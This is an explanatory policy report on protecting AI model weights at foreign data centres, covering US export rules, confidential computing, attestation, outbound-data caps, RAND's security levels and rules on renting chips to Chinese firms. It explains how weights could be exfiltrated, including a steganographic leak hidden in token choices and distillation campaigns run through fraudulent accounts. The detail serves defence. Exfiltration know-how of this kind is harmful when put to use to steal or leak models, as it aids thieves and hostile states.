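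The developer has no duty under export law to secure the server. It could rent space in a shared building, leave the disk unencrypted and let the landlord's technicians enter freely. If one of them stole the file, the developer would probably have broken no export rule, because it never sent the file to the thief. The technician would break US rules by passing the file to a listed company, but to enforce those rules, American officials would have to find the technician and persuade the Dutch authorities to help.

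| | Diffusion Rule, if BIS had enforced it | Rules since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the file to the subsidiary | No licence, if the site met the security duties | No licence, after checks on the recipient and use |
| Security of the server | FedRAMP High, separate machines, limits on outgoing data | No requirement |
| Staff at the site | Vetting for unescorted access | No vetting requirement |
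| Online use by a bank in India | Allowed | Allowed |
| A separate copy for that bank | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse | No licence, after the same checks |

The developer may well protect the server anyway, since the model was expensive to build. But a company weighs security against its own losses from a theft, which don't include the harm a foreign intelligence service might do with the model. The Diffusion Rule would have required the company to plan for that harm too.

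### Other countries' rules

European and British export law wouldn't require exporters to protect model weights either. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation treats sending software or technology electronically as an export, but neither its control list nor the British one has an entry for the weights of general-purpose models. Both systems have "catch-all" clauses that can require a licence for an unlisted item meant for weapons of mass destruction or for certain military uses in embargoed countries. The EU also has one for surveillance technology that might be used in repression. A Dutch exporter might therefore need a licence to send a model to a foreign police force, but these clauses wouldn't specify how to protect the file.

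China's export control catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 the government added several AI items, including technology for personalised recommendations, the kind that TikTok depends on. A Chinese company that sold such a model abroad might need approval to export the weights. The catalogue has no general threshold for training compute like the American one of 10²⁶ operations. The government has allowed DeepSeek and other developers to publish the weights of powerful models.

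### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through the cloud. According to WilmerHale, BIS had argued for the bill. It had some support from both parties but hadn't become law by mid-November 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

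An earlier bill, the ENFORCE Act, would have given BIS clearer authority to control exports of AI systems. It cleared a House committee in 2024 and lapsed at the end of that Congress.

Neither bill would by itself have required anyone to protect a model's weights. Both would have given BIS powers but left it to write the security duties. BIS arguably doesn't need a new law to do that for weights sent abroad as files, since it wrote such duties in January 2025 under the 2018 export control law.

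## What would keep model weights from being copied at a foreign site?

Encryption, protected chips, limits on outgoing data and careful control of staff can together make a model's weights very hard to copy at a foreign site. These measures work well against outside hackers and dishonest technicians, but much less well against a host that owns the machines, because the host can take the machines apart in private with no time limit.

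Suppose an American developer supplies a model with one trillion weights to a data centre in Poland owned by a local telecoms company. The company will run the model for Polish businesses, but the developer doesn't want the company to be able to read the weights.

### Encryption

The developer can encrypt the weights before they leave the United States and keep them encrypted on the Polish disks. Anyone who intercepts the transfer or removes a disk gets only scrambled data. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, recommends keys of at least 256 bits, which are too long to find by trial and error, and a separate system to manage and protect them.

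Every copy of the weights needs this protection. If an engineer makes a less secure copy for testing and forgets about it, a thief can steal that copy and avoid the other defences.

Encrypting the stored file protects the weights only until the model starts. Chips can't compute on encrypted numbers at a useful speed, so an ordinary server decrypts the weights into memory, where an administrator who controls the machine can read them.

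### Confidential computing

Confidential computing closes most of this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and uses keys that stay inside the chip to encrypt whatever that area writes to memory. It also blocks the operating system from reading the area. Large models run mostly on AI chips, so those chips and the links between them need the same protection.

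Chips vary in their support for confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a system that extends the protection across a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 processors, and reports that protected work runs at up to 98 percent of normal speed. Covering many chips matters because a trillion-weight model usually needs several at once. Google's own AI chips did not yet support confidential computing when elsiejang1 compared the options in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A developer that runs one model on several kinds of chip has to worry about the least secure kind.

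Buyers also need to ask what a "confidential" service protects. According to a white paper from Anthropic, such a system can protect the user's data, the model, or both. A bank might buy one that hides its questions from the cloud company but does not protect the model's weights.

According to RAND, the hardware must resist physical attack, keep the weights' decryption key inside its protected area, and run only audited and signed software that outputs nothing except the model's answers. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet protect against physical attack.

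### Attestation and key release

The developer in the United States can't see whether the Polish server is running in this mode, but attestation provides evidence. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When the server starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, which changes if even one line of the software changes, and uses the key to sign a report containing that fingerprint.

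A reference design from NVIDIA uses attestation to run a developer's model on a customer's premises:

1. The developer encrypts the model and lists the hardware and software it approves.
2. The customer loads the encrypted model onto its server and starts the protected area.
3. The server sends a signed report of what it is running to a key-release service.
4. The service checks the signature and compares the report with the developer's list.
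5. If they match, the service releases the key, and the protected area decrypts the weights.
6. The customer's questions go in and the answers come out, and the developer sees neither.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the responsibilities. The data centre's operator supplies the power, network and machines, but never gets the key or the readable weights. The developer gets no access to the customer's network, stored data or logs. Whoever runs the key-release service normally has no administrator rights over the servers. A technician in Poland who copied the whole disk would therefore still need the key, which the service would not send to a machine that failed the check.

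The exporter should probably run the key-release service itself, from its own country. If the telecoms company ran it, the company could add altered software to the approved list, and the service would release the key to that software. Running the service also lets the exporter withhold the key the next time a server restarts.

Attestation can show which software is running, but not whether that software is free of flaws. If the approved program has a flaw that lets an attacker read its memory by sending a specially written request, the fingerprint will still match. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against such flaws, a corrupt administrator at the key-release service, physical attack, or side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes.

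### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who gets past these protections still has to get the weights out of the site. A file of a terabyte or more is hard to send out unnoticed, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on the views of 21 experts. The site can make this even harder by limiting how much data can leave.

A model with one trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy all of it out over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day on outbound data would raise that to at least 100 days.

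The site has to send answers to its customers as well, so the cap can't be lower than its honest traffic. The time a thief needs is

days to copy the model = size of the model ÷ (daily cap − honest daily traffic).

If the Polish site sends 10 billion tokens a day at 4 bytes each, it needs 40 gigabytes. The company might set the cap at 80 gigabytes to leave room for busy days. That leaves 40 gigabytes a day for a thief, who could copy the model in 25 days.

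A thief may not need to copy the whole terabyte of weights. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will keep only 4 bits of each weight, because models still work fairly well at that precision. Many models also consist of separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time with 40 GB a day to spare |
|---|---|---|
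| All the weights at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 25 days |
| All the weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 12.5 days |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits | 125 GB | About 3 days |

RAND therefore recommends treating a model as at least ten times smaller than it is when setting an upload cap. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also concludes that compression makes theft easier and calls for strict upload limits.

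Compressing the legitimate traffic helps the defender in the same way. If the site could shrink each token to one byte, it would need only 10 gigabytes a day for its answers. A daily cap of 12 gigabytes would then leave 2 for the thief, who would need 500 days to copy the full terabyte, or 50 days for a tenth of it. But the site would have less room for a sudden rush of customers. Sites that also send images need much more bandwidth, so *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble the final output. The link between them can then have its own low cap.

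For sites that face foreign intelligence agencies, RAND suggests a much tighter limit. Hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, would limit all outgoing data each year to perhaps 5 percent of the model's size. For the Polish model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 34 million tokens a day. The site sends almost 300 times that many. The limit might suit a ministry, since 5,000 officials could each receive 6,800 tokens a day.

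The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have had different sites in mind, since a cap seems to suit a small site with predictable traffic much better than a site that serves a whole country.

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, uses them, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The paper also recommends a "one-in-one-out" policy, under which a server may send a message only in reply to a request. Malicious software on the server then can't start sending data by itself. Someone outside has to keep sending requests, and checks on customers' identities might expose that person.

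### Leaks hidden in the answers

Malicious software could also hide the weights in ordinary answers. A sentence can often continue in several equally good ways, and the software could encode the weights in its choices among them. Customers would notice nothing, and the traffic would stay under the cap.

Developers can look for this by rerunning some requests on a trusted computer. A model usually picks each next token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same seed, the trusted computer should pick almost exactly the same tokens. Too many differences suggest that something else is influencing the choice.

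*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a running score to this check. The operator can look at the score after every answer, indefinitely, and the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays below a preset level. In tests on four models, the method quickly caught every simulated leak that ignored the seed. Some leaks that took the seed into account and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for 250 answers.

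Leaks that slow are nearly useless for stealing a whole model. At 0.05 bits per token, the Polish site's 10 billion daily tokens would leak about 60 megabytes a day, and copying the full terabyte would take some 44 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 5,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, and the telecoms company already has the encrypted file that the key unlocks. So the software inside the protected area must have no way to read the key and pass it on.

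### Staff and the building

Caps on network traffic can't stop a technician from carrying out a drive that holds the weights, so the exporter depends on personnel and physical security rules to prevent that.

RAND suggests that no more than 20 people in an organisation should be able to copy the weights, and that at least two people should approve any change to sensitive software. For sites facing intelligence agencies, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes take effect, so that someone who hijacks two employees' computers overnight can't approve a malicious update before anyone notices. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger, but not on how many people should have access. Some thought a model could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical.

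At the Polish site, the developer could let the telecoms company's technicians replace faulty parts, while one team in the United States approved the software and another ran the key-release service. A technician could then steal the weights only with help from someone on those teams or by breaking the hardware's security.

The building needs guards, visitor records and regular searches for hidden devices. RAND's stricter measures include banning phones near the servers and removing or sealing unused ports. At the highest security level, staff inspect the equipment every week or so for drill holes and swapped cables, and nobody works on it alone.

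Tamper-evident seals show that someone has opened a machine, but they help only if someone the exporter trusts inspects them, and by then the weights may have been copied. A better enclosure detects the intrusion and erases the encryption keys. Banks already protect their own keys with small devices that do this, called hardware security modules. RAND would like a version for AI that holds the entire model and responds to queries but has no function for outputting the weights, though it knew of none in 2024.

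### When the host has the machines

Most of these measures assume that whoever controls the building wants to protect the weights. If the telecoms company wants to steal them, or the Polish government orders it to help, the guards, the technicians and the people who inspect the seals all work for the thief.

The thief can also study the hardware in a laboratory. Researchers have defeated confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors with physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek quotes researchers who say their attack also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips, because that attestation relies on the processors. A host that could forge an attestation report might obtain the key for a machine running the host's own software.

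Intel and AMD reply that they never promised to stop these physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to another finding, which AMD did not plan to fix. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company did release updates in December 2025, as an extra precaution, for a third finding that also required physical access.

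This is a reasonable answer for the usual customer, who rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly worries about hackers or a nosy administrator. The cloud company guards the building and would lose its business if it attacked its own machines. But an exporter may have to treat the building's owner as the most likely thief.

Intel advises anyone who relies on a machine to find out how well its surroundings protect it. During attestation, the owner can use certificates to show which machines it controls. An exporter could use these certificates to refuse a key to a server that had ended up in an unknown laboratory. They wouldn't stop a known owner from attacking the machine in its own server room, because it could still present genuine certificates.

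An exporter can reduce the risk by renting a locked room within the site and staffing it with its own people, but the room would still be under the host country's law. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for intelligence operations on their own soil. If the weights are valuable enough, the developer may be better off keeping them at home and selling access over the internet.

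### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a site needs depends on who might attack it. RAND identified 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and asked experts how feasible each would be for different attackers. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each including all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
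|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Basic encryption, multi-factor login, a record of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a management system, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying hard, approval by two people, frequent break-in tests |
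| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, which can each run over 100 a year | Confidential computing, hardware caps on outgoing data, a ban on devices near the servers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | An isolated network or tamperproof devices, armed guards, supervision of everyone |

The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. An intelligence agency may know of several software flaws that nobody else has discovered, so a single layer could fail without warning.

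Certification to an ordinary government standard isn't enough to meet these levels. FedRAMP High, which the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have required, is only one item on RAND's list for SL4.

SL4 also bars third parties from the weights and from the protected area around them. The telecoms company at the Polish site is a third party. Its technicians could maintain the cooling and power supply, but on a strict reading only the developer's own staff could repair the servers. For SL5 sites where a separate organisation runs the model, RAND expected the use of tamperproof devices that did not yet exist.

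The levels are rough guides, and the experts disagreed most about the top ones. A few thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The second group seems to have the better case at a foreign site, because a hostile host already has the physical access that other attackers have to gain.

### Building for the highest levels

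In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed an SL5 design that RAND believes engineers could build with proven technology.

The proposed data centre would only run finished models, not train new ones. It would have strictly separated sections joined by "data diodes", links that physically carry data in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of the most important components meet their specifications.

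The design achieves this by limiting outside connections, keeping the software fixed and allowing very few people to enter. These restrictions remove much of what makes a data centre useful. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would probably be too restrictive for the Polish company, which wants to offer new features to thousands of businesses.

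A separate group, the SL5 Task Force, is writing a standard. It has over 50 participants from AI laboratories, chipmakers, data centres and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first version of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sets out 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because a company can't add thick walls or a vetted workforce at short notice.

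The US government is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, an analysis of threats and gaps in existing protection. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft's recommendations as basic and connects the draft to the AI Action Plan's call for standards for high-security AI data centres. The agenda NIST (2026) issued for a workshop the same month included talks on the SL5 work, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres.

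### NIST's control overlays

NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI through "overlays", each a set of controls selected for one kind of system. The SP 800-53B baselines that the export programme cites leave out some of the controls most useful against theft of weights, and the overlays could add them.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, which will address model weights among other components. They cover organisations that use or adapt generative AI such as chatbots, organisations that use predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

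By then NIST had published only a concept paper, in August 2025, and the outline of one overlay, in January 2026. The outline is for predictive AI, such as systems that estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan. A consortium exporting a language model in December 2026 therefore doesn't yet have a finished NIST overlay to follow. None of the five use cases is specifically about a model on a foreign host's machines, either.

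### What the laboratories say they meet

In a May 2025 talk called *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing RAND's security level 2 (SL2) and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that the companies don't publish their levels.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which are named for its own scale of AI safety levels, not RAND's. It thinks developers will probably need security roughly equal to SL4 once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. But it recommends SL4 for the whole industry and says it can't commit to that unilaterally. It does promise "moonshot R&D for security" to look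 for unusual ways to stop the best-resourced attackers.

This promise is weaker than the one in Anthropic's earlier policy, which committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026, arguing that a developer that stops alone would leave the field to less careful rivals. The argument has some force for theft, because a spy agency that can't steal one company's model may be able to steal a similar one elsewhere, but it has less when one company is well ahead.

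A developer's security level at home also shows little about security at a foreign site. The developer could reach SL3 in its own data centres and then send a copy of the weights to a building where it doesn't choose the guards.

### Copying through the answers

Distillation bypasses all of these protections, because the copier trains a new model on the original model's answers without needing its weights. The method also has many legitimate uses, and laboratories regularly distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

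In February 2026, three leading American developers reported that others were doing this to their models on a large scale, according to Just Security. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. It attributes about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and at least 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the campaigns broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions.

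A cap on outgoing data would hardly have slowed this down. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, all 16 million would come to 64 gigabytes, which the Polish site sends to its customers in less than two days. Limits on each account wouldn't have helped much either, because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which is not unusual for a busy programmer.

Developers have a better chance of catching distillation if they look for patterns across many accounts, as RAND recommends. But in NVIDIA's design for customers' premises, the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers, so it would have to rely on the telecoms company to notice it. The telecoms company could also train its own model on the answers without breaking any of the protections around the weights.

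## What must foreign data centres promise, and whom may they serve?

A foreign data centre that wants advanced American chips may have to promise the US government to guard the machines and check who uses them. The security promises are mostly in negotiated deals whose wording the parties have not published, but the rules about customers are public. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the United States has generally needed an American licence to supply more than a fairly small amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an arms embargo.

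### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that American officials distrusted because of its links with Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which they described as a binding commitment on security, export control and responsible use of AI. They consulted the American and Emirati governments while drafting it, but neither government was a party. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

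The agreement isn't public, so outsiders know its terms only from what the companies and officials have said. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek damages from G42 through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. That would put Microsoft in the awkward position of enforcing American security policy against a company it partly owned.

G42 now runs American chips inside what it calls a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of controls that it says meets American security and export requirements. That may well be true, but an outsider can't check the claim against a public standard, as they could with a claim to meet FedRAMP High.

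### Chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both approvals required strict security and reporting, but the department did not publish the conditions.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) got much better terms in July 2026, when a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) allowed its government and approved companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. The government's exemption covers its agencies but not their contractors or state-owned corporations, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) reported that G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the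 country such as Amazon, Apple and xAI no longer need licences. Everyone else in the UAE still needs one, but Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* explains that other commercial companies can ask BIS to add them to the approved list.

A licence normally covers one buyer and one order, and BIS can attach conditions to it. An approved company can keep ordering without applying again, so BIS no longer gets to check on it with each order. BIS can presumably still remove a company from the approved list.

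BIS justified the change partly by the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS also cited the country's defence partnership with the United States, its help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and more than a trillion dollars of Emirati investment in the United States. These are good reasons to reward an ally, but only the commitments have much to do with chip security. The UAE is the only member of its new country group that doesn't belong to the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their lists of sensitive goods.

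### Qatar's deal

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate there. The department describes "rigorous security requirements" on physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, and promises that its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor compliance.

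The announcement doesn't explain any of these requirements. A term on "remote access" could ban Chinese customers, limit how much they rent, or only require the operator to keep a list of them. The announcement doesn't specify the type of chip either. If all 300,000 were Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022, they would provide about 4.7 billion TPP (total processing performance, the regulations' measure of computing power), compared with about 16 billion if they were B300s, a much newer model. A limit on the number of chips therefore allows more computing power each time Nvidia releases a faster chip.

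The division between the operators may do more for security than some of the unpublished terms. American officials can pressure an American operator in many ways because it has staff, property and other customers in the United States. QAI, by contrast, belongs to the state that also runs the local police and courts.

| Deal | Published | Only described by the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, April 2024 | Size of the investment | Commitments on security, export control and responsible use |
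| G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Maximum number of chips | Security and reporting conditions |
| UAE, July 2026 | Who can receive chips without a licence | The UAE's commitments to protect American technology |
| Qatar, November 2026 | Maximum number of chips, and the end date | Terms on physical access, remote access and KYC |

Governments have reasons to keep some details private, such as guard rotas, which would help a thief. But publishing a rule on which customers a data centre may accept would reveal little that a thief could use, and the United States has published such rules for a much less friendly destination.

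### The published conditions for China

In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider some chip exports to China and Macau case by case, where previously it would normally have refused them. The conditions are in the Federal Register (2026). They cover chips below 21,000 TPP that also meet a limit on memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. Among other things, the exporter must:

- give BIS a description of the recipient's KYC procedures, which must keep out military, weapons-related and blacklisted users
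- list any intended remote customers that are located in, or belong to companies from, eight places, including China, Russia and Iran
- describe the physical security of the site
- verify, if the recipient rents out computing power, that neither it nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees

The last condition restricts whom a Chinese company may give its own model to. It doesn't oblige anyone to protect the file from thieves.

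These terms are more specific than anything published about the Gulf, but they set no minimum for locks, guards or encryption. The exporter only has to describe the security, and BIS decides whether it is good enough. An independent American laboratory must test the speed of the chips in each shipment, usually by sampling, but it doesn't visit the site. BIS has promised to confirm the exporter's statements "using any methods it deems appropriate".

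The rule is oddly stricter on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries than on the companies themselves. If a company in Shanghai asks for H200s at home, BIS will judge the request on its merits, but it will normally refuse if the company's Malaysian subsidiary asks for the same chips.

### Why BIS regulated rented computing power

As the United States tightened limits on chip exports to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres in those countries rented computing power to Chinese companies, which apparently could legally use the chips remotely even though they couldn't legally buy them.

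The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre supplies or will supply more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in the group but identifies companies in China as the main target. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China.

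BIS will consider each application on its merits, so it is more open to a Chinese company renting chips abroad than buying them there.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

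A data centre crosses the threshold with its 758th H100, because 12 million divided by 15,832 is just under 758. National Law Review did the same calculation for newer hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

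The threshold is a small part of a large data centre's capacity. If QAI filled its whole Qatari allowance with B300s, it would reach the threshold by renting about 0.2 percent of them to Chinese companies, although the unpublished terms of its deal may be stricter.

A data centre that stays under the threshold can still train a useful model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At that rate, 757 H100s could do the same job in about five months without exceeding the threshold. A much larger model would be impractical, because at 40 percent of their top speed the same chips would need more than five years to do 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which the Diffusion Rule would have started to control a model's weights.

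TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not seem to depend on how long the chips are used. Under its wording, a Chinese company would exceed the threshold by renting 800 H100s for one afternoon but not by renting 700 for a year, even though the year's rental would provide far more computation.

### Linked sites and several customers

An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer over several linked data centres, because BIS adds up their computing power. Data centres are "linked" if their networks let them share resources, balance work and replicate data as a single system. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Norway and 400 in Sweden, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP. The total of 12.7 million requires a licence if the sites are linked, but neither site needs one if they work separately.

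Operators could respond by running separate systems for restricted customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider this.

The rule doesn't clearly settle whether to add together the TPP supplied to different customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at the same site. Each gets about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they get 14.2 million. A cautious operator would use the combined figure, because the threshold applies to what the data centre supplies to restricted "companies", in the plural.

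### An older rule for smaller sites

A data centre under 12 million TPP can still need a licence. Since 2023, BIS has required one for advanced chips that are "for an entity" based in a D:5 country or Macau. According to Mondaq, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this applies wherever the recipient is, so chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore need a licence too.

In the November rule, BIS also said it reads "for an entity" to include a restricted company that buys the chips indirectly, and one that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total computing power.

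| Data centre | Control from 2023, as BIS reads it | Control from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company | Licence needed, because the company uses more than half | Below the threshold |
| 10,000 H100s, of which 800 are rented to one Chinese company | Not triggered by 8 percent | Licence needed, because 800 H100s exceed 12 million TPP |

BIS maintains that the older control has always had this meaning, which would make some past rentals illegal. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Many operators would have had good reason to think such rentals were legal, because BIS's older opinions had treated rented computing power as outside its regulations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable".

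### Indirect customers

The November rule also applies when the Chinese company isn't the data centre's customer. According to Holland & Knight, it covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or supplies that company with models.

For example, an Indian software firm might rent 300 B300s in Norway to build a driving model for a Chinese carmaker. Even if the firm had no Chinese owners and did all the work itself, the data centre would need a licence, because it would be supplying computing power "for" the carmaker and 300 B300s come to 16.2 million TPP.

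It is unclear what counts as "providing" a model, though the idea of training one for somebody is fairly clear. Providing certainly seems to include handing over the finished weights. It might also include selling answers from a model that the Indian firm keeps, which would cover a good deal of ordinary software business.

### What a seller must find out

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which under the regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable. This can give sellers a reason not to ask questions, which BIS tried to prevent by making them responsible for finding out how the data centre checks its customers.

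The seller must obtain enough information about those checks to show BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the seller must treat this as a red flag. Unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping the chips, BIS will presume that the seller knew about a forbidden use.

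A data centre's ownership checks are broader than the licence test. A company headquartered in Singapore with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder may have no Chinese parent, so supplying it may need no licence. The data centre's checks should still find the shareholder, and somebody has to decide whether 30 percent amounts to control. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include companies that have control without majority ownership.

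BIS expects sellers to keep records of all this. A seller that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that it will need BIS's permission if it later supplies restricted companies above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

These duties give data centres a commercial reason to screen their customers, because an operator that can't answer questions about who its customers are will have trouble buying chips. The duties don't specify how much evidence is enough, so one seller may accept a one-page description of the screening procedure while another demands the names and owners of all large customers.

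Cloud contracts often don't require customers to disclose their own customers, so an operator may have no right to that information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to amend their contracts, and that their customers may have to amend theirs.

### One customer behind a subsidiary and a reseller

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a language model on 400 B300 chips. Its subsidiary in Dublin rents them from a reseller in London, which has a contract with a data centre in Norway. The Norwegian operator has never heard of the company in Shanghai and is about to order the chips from an American supplier.

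1. The supplier asks the operator how it checks its customers. The operator finds only the reseller on its books, and both the reseller and its parent company are British.
2. The rule covers indirect access, so the operator asks the reseller who will use the chips. The reseller names the Irish company.
3. The operator looks up the Irish company's owners and traces them to Shanghai. The company is restricted because its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
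4. The operator works out the computing power. The customer would get 400 × 54,000 = 21.6 million TPP, which is above the threshold.
5. The operator asks about the use. A language model doesn't qualify for any exemption, so the supplier needs a licence before it ships.

The reseller might have split the order, with 200 chips in Norway and 200 in Sweden. Each site would have 10.8 million TPP, and the supplier would need to know whether the sites were linked.

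If the reseller refused to name its customer, the operator couldn't answer the supplier's question at step 2. The supplier would then have to resolve the red flag, apply for a licence or give up the sale. The operator could solve the problem by dropping the reseller.

The Shanghai company might also sell the Irish subsidiary to its own founders, who live in Shanghai. The subsidiary would then have its headquarters in Dublin and no parent company. BIS added the question about ownership and control partly to catch restructurings like this, so the operator should still discover that the founders own the subsidiary. It is less clear whether their ownership alone would trigger the licence requirement.

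The test is least effective when someone lies convincingly. If the reseller invented an Irish customer and supplied plausible papers, the operator and the supplier might both lack "knowledge", and neither would have needed a licence.

### Chips already in place

The Norwegian data centre would need a licence even if it had owned the 400 chips for a year before the reseller called. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer within the country, even when the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner. The duty to get a licence falls on whoever has the chips, including a company that took no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for foreign sites run by American companies.

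A company also can't avoid the restrictions by building the chips into a foreign-made server. American export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but the exemption doesn't apply if the company knows the server will supply restricted companies above the threshold.

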